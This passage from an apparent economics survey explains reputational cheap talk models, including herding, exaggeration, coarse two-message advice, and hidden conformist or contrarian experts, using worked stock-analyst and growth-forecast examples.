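A forecast of 2% that proves accurate doesn't improve the forecaster's reputation, because precise and imprecise evidence are equally likely to lead to it. A forecast of 3% is no worse for their reputation if growth turns out to be 2%, and much better if it turns out to be 3%. But if growth moves the other way, the bold forecast badly damages their reputation.

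The risk of error doesn't keep forecasters honest. The honest forecast is the forecaster's best guess, so moving it very slightly barely changes its expected distance from the outcome, but moving it away from the consensus brings an immediate gain. A small exaggeration is therefore always worthwhile, although a large one may not be.

Exaggerating a forecast's distance from the consensus, like shading it towards the consensus, stops helping an expert's reputation once the evaluator expects it, because the expert can just as easily add another half a point.

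### When exaggeration survives

Exaggeration can survive when it has a downside for the person exaggerating. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, studied a manager who decides how much to invest in a project over time and wants to look like a fast learner. The manager knows how precise their information is. The market sees the investments but never the state, so it judges the manager by the investments alone. Because a manager with precise information should respond strongly to it, every manager responds more strongly than the information warrants.

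Ottaviani and Sørensen explain that the outcome changes completely because the manager in this model also cares about the return on the investment. Exaggeration lowers that return, so managers with different information choose different investments, and the market can infer exactly what each one knows. As in Holmström's rat race, the exaggeration fools nobody, but it still leads the firm to make the wrong investment.

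Prendergast and Stole find that the wish to look like a fast learner, which at first makes the manager bold, eventually makes the same manager too conservative and unwilling to change the investment when new information arrives. A manager who had precise information at the start should have little left to learn, so a late change suggests that the earlier decisions rested on poor information. Prendergast and Stole obtain both results without assuming that managers like or dislike risks to their reputation.

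If managers learn about their own ability as they gain experience, Avery and Chevalier's result implies the opposite effect of age. Young managers, who know little about their ability, would herd, and older ones would anti-herd. The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because they measure boldness against different things. Avery and Chevalier's experienced manager departs from what other people think, whereas Prendergast and Stole's sticks to their own earlier decisions, which may have been far from the consensus.

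The assumptions of the four models compare as follows:

| Model | What experts know about their own ability | Does the evaluator learn the state? | Role | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trueman | They know it | Yes | Advises | Forecasts lean towards prior expectations and other forecasts |
| Prendergast and Stole | They know it | No | Decides | Exaggeration at first, then too little change |
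| Avery and Chevalier | Nothing, or something, depending on the case | Yes | Decides | Herding without self-knowledge, anti-herding with enough |
| Levy | They know it | Yes | Decides | Too much contradiction of the prior and of advisers |

In the three models whose main result includes excessive boldness or contradiction, the expert makes the decision. In Trueman's model, the expert only gives advice, and the main result is conformity. But the two-signal example shows that advisers can bluff too, so bluffing doesn't require the power to decide. That power matters because a bluff then leads directly to a bad decision, whereas a sensible listener can discount an adviser's misleading message.

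Uninformed experts also bluff less when the person they advise later learns the truth. If the investor in the stock example never found out what the shares did, and able analysts still reported honestly, uninformed analysts would contradict the consensus 26% of the time, exactly as often as able ones. If they did so less often, predicting "fall" would be better for an analyst's reputation than agreeing with the consensus. Because the investor does find out, they contradict it only 19% of the time. When experts did not know their own ability, concealing the truth strengthened the pressure to conform, so the effect of checking depends on whether experts know how able they are.

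### An informative equilibrium at every prior

According to Proposition 7 of Ottaviani and Sørensen, experts who know their own ability can also give informative advice at any prior, however lopsided, in a richer version of the model, where the signal can take any value between −1 and 1 and ability any value between 0 and 1. The expert's opinion about the state depends only on their product, so a mediocre expert with a strong signal can reach the same opinion as an excellent expert with a weaker one. In the informative equilibrium, the expert reports only whether this product is above or below a threshold.

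Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that a suitable threshold exists by considering what an expert exactly at the threshold would prefer to say as it moves. If the threshold were so high that only the most able experts with the strongest signals could exceed it, saying "above" would nearly prove ability, whatever happened afterwards. Saying "below" would leave reputation roughly unchanged, because almost everybody else would say it, so the expert at the threshold would prefer "above". If the threshold were very low, the same reasoning would make that expert prefer "below". Somewhere between the two extremes, the expert at the threshold is indifferent. Experts with higher products then prefer "above" and those with lower products prefer "below", so each has a reason to report their side honestly.

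This is probably the best argument for the contradiction view, since it means a strong consensus need not silence everybody. The most able experts are confident enough to oppose it, and they keep a fairly good reputation even if they turn out wrong. But the proposition guarantees only that experts reveal some information, which may be little when the consensus is very strong. In the two-signal example with a prior of 99%, an analyst who says "fall" lowers the probability of a rise only to about 95%.

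### When the audience asks for evidence

Experts who know their own ability can still be tempted to conform. In the two-signal model with a prior of 80%, an uninformed analyst with bad news would rather say "rise" if the investor expects honest reports, because saying "rise" gives an expected reputation of 0.55 and reporting the bad news gives 0.26. An able analyst with bad news is tempted only once the prior passes 90%. Ottaviani and Sørensen find the same pattern with continuous signals. When the evaluator expects experts to report their raw signals, every expert wants to move the report towards the consensus, though in their examples abler experts are less tempted.

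Whether experts are tempted to understate or exaggerate therefore depends on whether the audience thinks it is hearing their evidence or their best estimate. Take the better forecaster, whose evidence points to growth of 4% and whose honest estimate is 3.5%. If clients ask what the evidence shows, they will judge the forecaster by how close the answer comes to actual growth, so the forecaster is tempted to say 3.5% instead of 4%. If they ask for a best estimate, the forecaster is tempted to say something above 3.5%. Both answers are meant to make the evidence look more precise.

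Even in an equilibrium where weak experts bluff, able ones can sound too moderate. An able analyst with bad news believes that a rise is 31% likely, but can't convey this. An investor who hears "fall" believes that a rise is 51% likely, because the word might come from an uninformed analyst, who believes that a rise is 80% likely. Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples suggest that this is common, and that abler experts' messages lean towards the consensus more often, because experts with less extreme opinions send the same messages.

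## The view that reputation makes advice vaguer, not slanted

A listener who knows how experts behave can correct for a slant but not for vagueness. If every analyst overstated the chance of a rise by ten percentage points, an investor who knew this could subtract ten points and lose no information. But if analysts with quite different evidence all say "rise", the investor can't tell how their evidence differs. This is why Ottaviani and Sørensen think the lasting damage from a concern for reputation is a loss of detail.

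With only two signals there is little detail to lose. In *Professional Advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen therefore let the signal *s* take any value from −1 (the worst news) to 1 (the best). An expert of ability *t* receives it with probability density (1 + *stx*)/2, where *x* is 1 if the shares rise and −1 if they fall. Suppose again that ability is 0.8 or 0 with equal probability, which makes the average 0.4, and that the prior is even. Bayes' rule then gives

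P(rise | *s*) = (1 + 0.4*s*)/2

The strongest good news puts the probability of a rise at 70%, as good news did in the two-signal model. Good news half as strong puts it at 60%, and a signal of zero leaves it at 50%.

### Why full honesty fails

Suppose the investor believes whatever strength of evidence the analyst reports. An analyst with the strongest good news, who thinks a rise is 70% likely, faces these prospects:

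| Reported signal | Reputation if the shares rise | Reputation if they fall | Expected reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 0.643 | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.632 | 0.219 | 0.508 |
| 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.375 | 0.521 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

An adviser who reports 0.9 instead of 1 loses about 0.01 if the shares rise and gains 0.05 if they fall. The best report is about 0.52, roughly half the true strength.

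*Supplementary Material on Reputational Cheap Talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) gives a general reason for this. With an even prior, an analyst learns nothing about their own ability from a signal alone, so every honest analyst expects a reputation of 0.50, including one who reports 0.5. An analyst with a signal of 1 is more confident of a rise than one with a signal of 0.5, and so expects a reputation above 0.50 from reporting 0.5.

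In the two-signal model, an analyst with good news could lie only by claiming bad news. With an even prior, that lie was more likely to hurt the analyst's reputation than help it, so the analyst told the truth. Ottaviani and Sørensen consider this an artifact of having only two signals. When evidence varies in strength, an expert can tell small lies, which are much harder to deter.

Their Proposition 1 generalizes the point. Let *V*(*m* | *s*) be the payoff that an expert with signal *s* expects from reporting *m* to an evaluator who expects honesty. If honesty is the best choice, a tiny change in the report can't help, so the slope of *V* with respect to *m* must be zero at the honest report:

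*V*ₘ(*s* | *s*) = 0

Experts can be honest over a range of signals only if this holds at every signal in the range. In the example it holds only at *s* = 0.

Honesty could hold everywhere for some other prior, but only by coincidence. The slope is an average over the possible states, weighted by how likely the expert thinks each one is. If a slightly higher report would help in some states and hurt in others, and these effects happen to cancel, a small shift in the prior towards the states where it helps will upset the balance. The proposition is therefore that honesty fails for an "open and dense" set of priors and reward functions, meaning that it also fails for all sufficiently similar priors and rewards, and that an arbitrarily small change can destroy it where it holds. The proof requires signals to vary smoothly, and it excludes signals that reveal nothing about ability even after the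 evaluator has seen the state.

Proposition 4 gives the direction of the temptation:

*V*ₘ(*s* | *s*) = cov[ *v*(*t*), *f*ₘ(*s* | *t*, *x*)/*f*(*s* | *t*, *x*) − *f*ₘ(*s* | *x*)/*f*(*s* | *x*) | *s* ]

Here *v*(*t*) is what a reputation for ability *t* is worth to the expert. The density *f*(*s* | *t*, *x*) measures how likely an expert of that ability is to receive signal *s* in state *x*, and *f*(*s* | *x*) is its average over all abilities. Each ratio is the proportional change in a density when the signal rises slightly. If a higher signal would look more typical of able experts than of experts in general, the covariance is positive and the expert wants to report a higher signal. If it would look less typical, the expert wants to report a lower one.

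For the analyst with the strongest good news, the covariance is about −0.095 when *v* is 1 for able experts and 0 for others. Able analysts rarely see such good news before a fall, and the stronger the news, the more rarely they see it. A bold claim that turns out wrong is therefore especially damaging, and toning it down slightly makes the analyst seem much less likely to be uninformed.

An employer could offset the temptation by paying experts more for the reports they would otherwise avoid. In the example, this means a bonus for strong claims in either direction. The formula Ottaviani and Sørensen print for this payment is missing a minus sign, and as printed it would double the temptation.

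### Two cases in which honesty survives

In Proposition 2, the expert learns the exact value of the state with probability *t* and otherwise draws a random number, without knowing which has happened. The state can be any number in a range, and each single number has zero probability beforehand. Suppose the random draws follow the same distribution as the state, and the two possible abilities are the same as above. An honest report is then exactly right 40% of the time, which proves ability, and otherwise leaves a reputation of 0.167, so honesty gives an expected reputation of 0.50. Any other report has no chance of being exactly right, so it gives a reputation of 0.167. The expert gains nothing by moving the report towards the consensus, because a wrong report leaves the same reputation however close it is to the truth.

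Proposition 3 covers a case with no consensus. The state is a point on a circle, every point is equally likely, and signals scatter symmetrically around the true one. An example is predicting wind direction in a place where the wind blows equally often from every side. The expert's best guess is then the signal itself, so the honest report is also the one that looks best. In the growth example, by contrast, the private evidence pointed to 4% but the best guess was 3%, because the forecaster also used the prior. Marinovic and colleagues trace the conflict to this gap between the private evidence and the best guess. The evaluator wants to filter the public information out of a forecast to see what the forecaster knew, while the forecaster wants to use that information to make the forecast more accurate.

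Both cases are unusual. Few experts know a quantity either exactly or not at all, and few make predictions about something the public knows nothing about.

Experts can also be honest about evidence whose quality has nothing to do with their ability. An analyst who passes on a figure from the company's auditor reveals no skill, and in one equilibrium the analyst reports the figure accurately and says nothing informative about anything else. But the figure also changes what the investor expects the analyst's own research to show. If the analyst also reports on that research, the figure affects how good the research looks, and the analyst may no longer want to report the figure accurately.

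### No more than two messages

Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that in their model an informative equilibrium has exactly two messages, one for signals above some dividing line and one for signals below it. An expert can therefore convey the direction of the evidence but not its strength. For stock analysts, even a scale of four broad grades, such as "strong buy", "buy", "sell" and "strong sell", would be too fine. Their paper opens with a remark from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* that economists predict the direction of events better than their magnitude.

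With an even prior the proof is short. What matters about a message is the average signal of the analysts who send it. If that average is *m*, an analyst with signal *s* expects a reputation of

0.5 + 0.08 × *m*(*s* − *m*)/(1 − 0.16*m*²)

For an analyst with good news, this is above 0.5 when the message understates the news and below 0.5 when the message overstates it. Suppose there were two grades of good news, one milder and one stronger. An analyst whose evidence fell on the border between them would have to be indifferent between reporting one and the other. But the milder grade understates this analyst's evidence and the stronger one overstates it, so the analyst prefers the milder grade. This rules out two grades of good news, and the same argument rules out two grades of bad news.

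Suppose "buy" is meant for signals between 0 and 0.5, and "strong buy" for anything higher. An analyst with a signal of 0.5 expects a reputation of 0.505 from "buy" and 0.484 from "strong buy". If the investor interprets the grades as intended, only analysts with signals above 0.97 choose "strong buy". Once the investor realizes this, "strong buy" becomes such an extreme claim that no analyst wants to make it.

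The limit of two messages depends on how the signals are distributed. Ottaviani and Sørensen construct an example in which uninformed experts get extreme signals more often than informed ones. Moderate evidence then suggests ability, and an equilibrium with three messages exists. Coarse advice is the general result, because Proposition 1 rules out full honesty under much weaker assumptions.

Growth forecasters face the same limit. Suppose growth varies around 2% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the error in each forecaster's private evidence has the same standard deviation. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's two-message equilibrium, forecasters then publish only two figures, about 2.6% and 1.4%. A forecaster whose evidence points to 4% and one whose evidence points to 2.2% both announce 2.6%, although their honest forecasts would be 3% and 2.1%.

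### Why the biases cancel

In the stock example with an even prior, the dividing line is at zero. Analysts' private estimates of the chance of a rise range from 30% to 70%. Those above 50% say "rise" and those below say "fall". An investor who hears "rise" puts the probability at 60%, whether the analyst privately thinks it is 51% or 70%.

Compared with their own opinions, almost all of these analysts give biased advice. An analyst who says "rise" leads the investor to put the chance of a rise at 60%, which is too close to the consensus if the analyst believes 70% and too far from it if the analyst believes 52%. But the private estimates of analysts who say "rise" are spread evenly between 50% and 70%, so they average 60% and the errors cancel.

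They cancel in every equilibrium, for a reason that has little to do with reputation. Let *M* be the set of signals and abilities that lead experts to send a particular message. The law of iterated expectations states that

E[*x* | *M*] = E[ E[*x* | *s*, *t*] | *M* ]

The left side is the audience's estimate of the state after hearing the message, and the right side is the average estimate of the experts who send it. Since the two are equal, Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that if some experts who send a message bias it one way, others must bias it the other way. This holds whether or not experts know their own ability, but only if the audience starts from the same prior as the experts and knows which experts send which message.

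Vague advice can still lead to worse decisions, even when it is unbiased. An investor who breaks even at a 50% probability of a rise loses nothing here, because "rise" and "fall" are enough to make the right choice. An investor who needs a probability of at least 65% never buys, although one analyst in eight has evidence that would justify it. The evaluator also learns less about the analyst's ability. A correct "rise" raises the analyst's reputation to 0.583 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.375, and the variance of reputations is about 30% lower than under full honesty.

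### Reporting the less likely state

When the prior is slightly uneven, some analysts predict the outcome that both they and the public consider less likely. Suppose the prior probability of a rise is 50.2%. An analyst with no news now leans slightly towards a rise, so the dividing line can't stay at zero. In one equilibrium it moves up to about 0.25, and only analysts whose good news is stronger than that say "rise".

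| Message | Investor's probability of a rise | Reputation if the message is right | Reputation if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rise" | 63% | 0.600 | 0.333 |
| "Fall" | 43% | 0.565 | 0.412 |

"Rise" has become a bolder claim and "fall" a safer one, because "fall" now comes from analysts with bad news, no news or slightly good news. An analyst at the cutoff between the two messages thinks a rise is 55% likely, but expects a reputation of 0.48 from either message. Analysts who put the chance of a rise between 50% and 55%, about 13% of the total, say "fall". Ottaviani and Sørensen describe this as contrarian behavior. These analysts choose the message that puts less of their reputation at risk. They aren't showing off, since they know no more about their ability than the investor does. The investor allows for this behavior too, because 43% is the average private estimate of everyone who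 says "fall".

Moving the line can compensate for only a very small imbalance in the prior. A higher line makes "rise" a riskier claim, but the analyst on the line then has better news and is more confident of a rise, so the two effects almost cancel. With average ability of 0.4, informative advice is possible only if the prior is between about 49.7% and 50.3%, compared with 30% to 70% in the two-signal model. With average ability of 0.5, Ottaviani and Sørensen put the upper limit at 50.7%. The limit can't exceed two thirds, however good the experts are.

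At most priors in this model, the advice is so vague that it conveys nothing, which is awkward for the view that reputation only makes advice vaguer. This result depends on a limit to how strong a signal can be. Normally distributed signals, as in the growth example, have no such limit, and a two-message equilibrium exists however precise the public information is.

### Comparison with biased advisers

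Crawford and Sobel's partisan advisers also report only which interval their information falls in. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the reputational game has a similar form. The evaluator tries to guess the expert's signal, and the expert prefers a somewhat different guess.

A partisan adviser who always wants a higher action can still communicate something, but a reputation-minded expert who would always like to claim a higher signal communicates nothing. This is because informative equilibria exist only when experts with good news and experts with bad news both want to tone down their news.

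The two models also differ in how detailed advice can become. In the example where the sender wanted an action 0.05 too high, the most detailed equilibrium had three intervals. If the difference were only 0.01, it would have seven. In the reputational model, a better reputation, meaning higher average ability, never allows more than two messages and may not make even those two more informative. In one numerical example with a prior of 50.5%, a favourable message raises the probability to 67.07% when the expert's average ability is 0.49, and to very slightly less, 67.06%, when it is 0.50.

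### When the slant returns

Biases cancel only if the audience interprets the messages correctly. Suppose the investor keeps taking every report at face value. Analysts with the strongest good news then report about half its strength, so the investor's estimate is 60% instead of 70%. Analysts with good news half as strong leave the estimate at 55% instead of 60%, and those with bad news understate it in the same way. Every report is closer to the consensus than the evidence justifies, although reports still vary with the strength of the evidence.

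The slant can also persist when the expert makes the decision, as it does for Prendergast and Stole's managers. In their supplement, Ottaviani and Sørensen instead have a client make the decision, and the expert cares about both reputation and the accuracy of that decision. If the expert puts enough weight on reputation, there are still at most two messages, or three when the expected state is exactly neutral. The advice is still cheap talk because the client decides what to do with it.

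Marinovic and colleagues study forecasters who care about reputation but can also win a prize for accuracy. The prize makes pay depend directly on the published number, so forecasters with different evidence can publish different numbers, and an observer who knows their incentives can work out the evidence. The numbers are still slanted unless the two motives happen to balance. If reputation matters enough, this equilibrium disappears and forecasts become coarse again.

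## Experts known or suspected to favour agreement or disagreement

Some experts have reasons to agree or disagree that are unrelated to the evidence. A fund manager may send more business to analysts who share the manager's optimism, and a newsletter writer may sell more subscriptions by predicting a crash. Conformist types gain from agreeing with the consensus or agree with it whatever their signal, while contrarian types gain from disagreeing or always disagree. If the audience can't tell who these experts are, their presence also changes how it judges everyone else.

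### One condition for honesty

In the two-signal stock example, suppose the consensus favours a rise, so that saying "rise" is agreement and saying "fall" is dissent. The analyst's payoff depends on the message and the outcome, which gives four cases: correct agreement, wrong agreement, correct dissent and wrong dissent. If *p* is the analyst's probability of a rise after seeing the signal, agreement is the better choice when

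*p* × (correct agreement − wrong dissent) ≥ (1 − *p*) × (correct dissent − wrong agreement)

The left side is what agreement gains if the shares rise, and the right side is what dissent gains if they fall. Let *z* be the ratio of the two gains:

*z* = (correct dissent − wrong agreement) / (correct agreement − wrong dissent)

If both gains are positive, the analyst prefers to agree when the odds of a rise, *p*/(1 − *p*), are at least *z*. Good news multiplies the prior odds by *A* = (1 + E*t*)/(1 − E*t*), and bad news divides them by *A*. An analyst with good news will say "rise" and one with bad news will say "fall" when

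*z*/*A* ≤ *q*/(1 − *q*) ≤ *zA*

When average ability is 0.4, *A* is 7/3. Ottaviani and Sørensen's truth-telling range is the case *z* = 1, where a correct forecast is worth the same whichever outcome it predicts.

The upper limit on the odds is always *A*² times the lower limit, so changing *z* moves the range without changing its width in log odds. Contrarians can therefore make honesty possible against a stronger consensus, but they then always make it impossible at some other priors where it would have been possible without them.

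### A taste the audience knows about

Suppose everyone knows that the analyst gets a bonus for saying "rise", whatever the shares then do. Without the bonus, the stake in being right is 0.643 − 0.167, or 0.476, and the bonus is 0.2 of that. If the shares fall, dissent beats agreement by only 0.8 of the stake, and if they rise, agreement beats dissent by 1.2. So *z* is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67, and the highest odds at which the analyst will report bad news are 0.67 × 7/3, or 1.56, which is a prior of 0.61, down from 0.70 without the bonus.

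| Bonus, as a share of the stake | *z* | Priors at which honesty is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for saying "rise" | 0.67 | 0.22 to 0.61 |
| None | 1 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| 0.2 for saying "fall" | 1.5 | 0.39 to 0.78 |
| 0.6 for saying "fall" | 4 | 0.63 to 0.90 |

The analyst earns these bonuses for saying a particular word, whether or not it matches the consensus. When the prior probability of a rise is below 50%, "fall" becomes the consensus. For an analyst who likes dissent itself, therefore, only the part of the range above 50% applies, along with its mirror image below 50%.

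A moderate taste for dissent can be useful. In the opening example, an analyst with bad news echoed the 80% consensus. Any known dissent bonus between about 0.27 and 0.80 of the stake would make honest reporting possible there. The investor would then learn everything the analyst knows, because honest reports of both signals contain no bias to correct.

The same bonus does harm when opinion is more evenly divided. With a dissent bonus of 0.6, the analyst says "rise" only when a rise is at least 80% likely. If the prior probability of a rise is 60%, good news raises it to only 78%, so even an analyst with good news says "fall". An employer who wants to reward dissent therefore needs to know roughly how strong the consensus is. If a bonus exceeds the whole stake, the analyst gives the rewarded forecast regardless of the evidence.

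Strictly speaking, this is no longer cheap talk, since the bonus depends directly on the message.

### Experts whose type is hidden

The audience often can't tell which experts prefer to agree or disagree with the consensus. Suppose half of all experts always say "rise", whatever their signal, and the other half care only about their reputation for ability. The two halves are equally able, and the evaluator expects the second half to be honest.

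An expert who wrongly says "rise" may now have ignored their signal, so the mistake is weaker evidence of low ability. Suppose the shares are going to fall. Of 1,000 able experts, 500 say "rise" because they always do, and another 50 say it because they received the wrong signal. Of 1,000 experts with worthless signals, 750 say it. The reputation after wrong agreement is therefore 550/1,300, or 0.423, instead of 0.167. The reputation after wrong dissent does not improve in this way, because only experts who follow their signals ever dissent.

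| | All honest | Half always agree | Half always dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct agreement | 0.643 | 0.559 | 0.643 |
| Wrong agreement | 0.167 | 0.423 | 0.167 |
| Correct dissent | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.559 |
| Wrong dissent | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.423 |
| *z* | 1 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| Priors at which honesty is possible | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.19 to 0.57 | 0.43 to 0.81 |

Hidden conformists lower the upper limit from 0.70 to 0.57. They make agreement safer, so other experts agree more readily. Hidden contrarians raise the limit to 0.81 by making wrong dissent more forgivable.

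When the prior probability of a rise is 0.75, analysts who all care only about their reputation for ability cannot report honestly, but if half of all experts always dissent, the other half can. An analyst with bad news still thinks a rise is 56% likely, but expects a reputation of 0.48 from saying "fall" and 0.43 from saying "rise", and so reports the bad news. The advice as a whole becomes informative, even though the reports of the experts who always dissent carry no information.

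Most of that information comes from agreement. Dissent lowers the probability of a rise only from 0.75 to 0.70, because 70% of all messages are now "fall" and most of those come from contrarians. Agreement raises it from 0.75 to 0.875, the same as if every expert were honest, because contrarians never agree. This advice would help an investor who needs at least an 80% chance of a rise before buying, but not one who would buy at anything above 50%, because the probability stays well above 50% even after dissent.

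A known taste for dissent would work better here. With a dissent bonus of 0.2, every analyst could report honestly at 0.75, and a report of "fall" would lower the probability to 0.56.

Hidden contrarians can raise the limit, the prior above which honesty is impossible, to no more than 0.845. If nearly all experts always dissent, saying "fall" leaves an expert's reputation at about 0.50. An expert can then expect a higher reputation from saying "rise" only if a rise is more than 70% likely, and an expert with bad news is that confident only if the prior exceeds 0.845. By the same reasoning, hidden conformists can't lower the limit below 0.50. Equal numbers of the two types leave it at 0.70, because mistakes in either direction are then equally excusable.

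These results depend on the assumption that type and ability are unrelated. If contrarians were more able than average, dissent would also be a sign of ability, and experts would have another reason to dissent.

### Publishing experts' leanings

If the evaluator could identify the conformists and contrarians, the remaining experts could be honest only at priors in the ordinary range of 0.30 to 0.70. Exposing conformists would therefore make honesty possible at a prior of 0.65, while exposing contrarians would make it impossible at 0.75.

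That calculation concerns experts with no leaning, whereas Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026), in *Anonymous Accountability*, ask how to get honest reports from experts who have one. They consider a panel of named experts, each of whom leans towards one conclusion, perhaps because of a financial tie, and is privately worse off for reporting against it. The experts don't know their own ability. An auditor knows their leanings and, after they report, publishes every expert's leaning, only the number who lean each way, or nothing. Everyone later learns the truth.

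When nearly all experts follow their leanings, publishing each expert's leaning gives them an excuse for mistakes. For example, the market expects an expert with industry ties to call a product safe, so it hardly changes its view of that expert's ability even if the product proves dangerous. If the leanings stay secret, the same mistake damages the expert's reputation. In a large panel, the reputational gain from following evidence against one's leaning is four times as large under secrecy as under full publication.

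For instance, suppose the accuracy figures are those of the stock example and experts whose evidence contradicts their leaning follow the evidence one time in ten. Following the evidence then raises such an expert's expected reputation by about 0.004 if leanings are public and 0.016 if they are secret.

Publishing only the totals raises the gain further, to five times the gain under full publication. The market knows how many experts lean each way but not which ones, so when an expert reports against their own leaning, the market also changes its guesses about the rest of the panel. Lukyanov and Salakhov also prove that, if the experts' behaviour is held fixed, an outsider can learn as much about the state from the totals and the named reports as they could with a full list of leanings. Within the class of strategies they study, there are some levels of career stakes at which only this policy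 makes informative reports possible. The policy requires that outsiders can't already guess the leanings from public affiliations, but on many scientific panels they seem likely to be able to.

### Avoiding an appearance of bias

The experts discussed so far want to look competent. Experts may also want to look unbiased, which pushes them to advise against the side they are suspected of favouring. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, studies an adviser who shares the decision maker's aims but might be mistaken for one who doesn't. One of his examples is a financial adviser whom the investor suspects of trying to sell off surplus stock.

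The adviser receives a noisy signal and says "rise" or "fall", the investor decides how much to invest, and both then see what the shares do. They repeat this once with a new investment. A good adviser wants the investor to choose the right amount both times, while a biased adviser always wants a larger investment. The good adviser cares about reputation only because an investor who trusts the adviser will make better use of the next advice.

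Suppose rises and falls are equally likely, signals are right 75% of the time, and half of all advisers are biased. Suppose also that good advisers are honest and biased ones always say "rise", which Morris finds they do if both investments matter equally to them. Bayes' rule then gives the following probabilities that the adviser is good:

P(good | "rise", and the shares rise) = 0.375/0.875 ≈ 0.43

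P(good | "rise", and the shares fall) = 0.125/0.625 = 0.20

P(good | "fall") = 1

Morris proves that in any informative equilibrium, predicting a rise lowers an adviser's reputation and predicting a fall raises it, whatever the outcome, because biased advisers predict a rise more often than good ones do. In terms of the earlier condition, *z* is negative. An adviser who cared only about looking unbiased would always predict a fall, and so would not report honestly under any prior.

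Concern for the current investment can keep the good adviser honest. Suppose the right amount to invest is 1 if the shares rise and 0 if they fall, and the investor's loss is the square of the error. A good adviser with good news wants the investor to invest 0.75. Saying "rise" leads to an investment of 0.58, because the investor allows for possible bias, and saying "fall" leads to 0.25. Lying by saying "fall" therefore raises the expected loss on this investment by 0.222. Telling the truth makes the investor more suspicious next time, which raises the expected loss on the next investment by about 0.019. The good adviser is therefore honest unless the next investment matters more than about 12 times as much as this one.

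Beyond that point, the advice becomes less informative. If good advisers sometimes say "fall" despite good news, then "rise" is even more likely to have come from a biased adviser. The investor responds less to it, which gives a good adviser less reason to say it. Morris shows that if the second decision matters enough to the good adviser, the first conversation conveys nothing at all. Surprisingly, a stronger wish to stand apart from biased advisers does not make good advisers easier to identify. The only deterrent to saying "fall" is that the investor acts on it, and the investor stops acting on it when everyone says it. If the adviser made the investment instead, a good adviser could demonstrate a lack of bias by investing very little.

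The loss of information is most certain when the current decision is comparatively unimportant, which limits the damage. Suspicion also has benefits, because biased advisers may sometimes tell the truth to protect their reputation, and the investor may learn whom to trust. Morris finds that these benefits may or may not outweigh the loss of honest advice, depending on the parameters.

The result also depends on advisers being suspected of bias in only one direction. If as many biased advisers want more investment as want less, good advisers can be honest in the two-signal model. Similarly, equal numbers of hidden conformists and contrarians left the truth-telling range unchanged. With more than two signals, Morris expects messages to cluster in the middle.

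### Looking able and looking unbiased

In the stock example with hidden conformists, an analyst who wants to seem able is tempted to agree with the consensus, because wrong agreement is easy to excuse. Wanting to seem unbiased instead tempts the analyst to disagree, because conformists never dissent.

Even a small concern for looking unbiased can cancel the first temptation. When half of all experts always say "rise", dissent proves that an expert isn't one of them. After agreement, the chance that the expert is honest is 0.41 if the forecast was correct and 0.23 if it was wrong. If the analyst also values this reputation for honesty, but gives it only an eighth of the weight of the reputation for ability, *z* returns to about 1 and the upper limit rises from 0.57 to 0.70. With a quarter of the weight, honesty is possible at priors from 0.42 to 0.80. With more than two thirds, the analyst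 prefers dissent whatever the evidence, and the advice becomes worthless in the way Morris describes.

In Pavesi and Scotti's *Good Lies* (2017), a decision maker consults an expert, sees the outcome and decides whether to rehire the expert. The decision maker is unsure both how able the expert is and whether the expert favours one course of action. Pavesi and Scotti find that strong career concerns can make both biased and unbiased experts report honestly. They conclude that Morris's result, that communication breaks down when experts care a great deal about reputation, depends on only one quality being in doubt. If ability is also in doubt, experts can still earn credit for recommending the course they are suspected of favouring, provided the recommendation proves correct.

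Honesty of this kind hides who is biased, because both types say the same things. A decision maker who cares more about later decisions may therefore prefer an equilibrium in which biased experts sometimes lie, make more mistakes and lose their jobs. Pavesi and Scotti show that this can happen when most experts are able, which leaves little to learn about ability. In another equilibrium, a patient plans to leave any doctor who recommends a treatment that biased doctors are known to profit from. Unbiased doctors then never recommend it, even to patients who need it. Some patients might still prefer this to universal honesty if they care enough about finding a trustworthy doctor for a more serious illness later.

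A reputation for ability can also make a biased expert more dangerous. In earlier work on conflicts of interest, Pavesi and Scotti point out that experts who are considered able can sway people more easily, and so have more to gain from misleading them. When the conflict of interest is severe, an expert with a weaker reputation may be the better choice.

### Contradicting the norm to earn trust

In Morris's model, a good adviser makes the suspect statement only if they believe it. Chen and Ishida (2014), in *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness*, add a third period and another type of expert, who always tells the truth, whatever the consequences. In their model, people can say unpopular things they don't believe, even when doing so damages their reputation.

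The biased expert may want to pass for this honest type, and can try early on by telling the truth when it goes against the expert's own interest. If biased experts want this badly enough, a good expert can stand apart from them by falsely making the suspect statement. Chen and Ishida prove that this cannot happen with only two periods, even if some experts are always honest. There is then only one chance to build a reputation, and good and honest experts behave identically in the last period, so nobody gains by seeming honest instead of good. Chen and Ishida also show that the lie can benefit the decision maker, who finds out sooner which experts are biased. The effect seems rather delicate, but it shows that a provocative statement isn't proof of sincerity.

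Nica (2023), in *Reputation formation and reinforcement of biases in a post-truth world*, drops the assumption that the decision maker eventually learns the truth. Because the decision maker never observes the state, they have to use the expert's reputation to judge the report and the report to judge the reputation. The expert has reason both to disavow any suspected bias and to influence what the decision maker later believes about the state. Nica finds that a biased expert may never become honest, and that both biased and unbiased experts may lie to seem unbiased.

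In the investment example, if the investor never sees what the shares do, every adviser who says "rise" is judged to have a 0.33 chance of being good. If the investor does see it, an adviser with good news who says "rise" expects that figure to be 0.37, and one with bad news expects 0.26. Hiding the outcome therefore lowers the expected reputation of advisers who say "rise" with evidence and raises that of advisers who say it without.

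Nica adds that disavowing a bias usually looks like conforming to a norm, but may also come from a wish to be contrarian. How it looks depends on what people suspected of the bias tend to say. If an audience suspects experts of parroting the consensus, an expert has to contradict it to seem unbiased.

### How a taste for dissent affects later experts

When experts speak in turn, a taste for dissent also changes what later experts learn from earlier ones. Models of this effect leave out the evaluator and assume that each person wants to make the right choice and also gains directly from making a less popular one.

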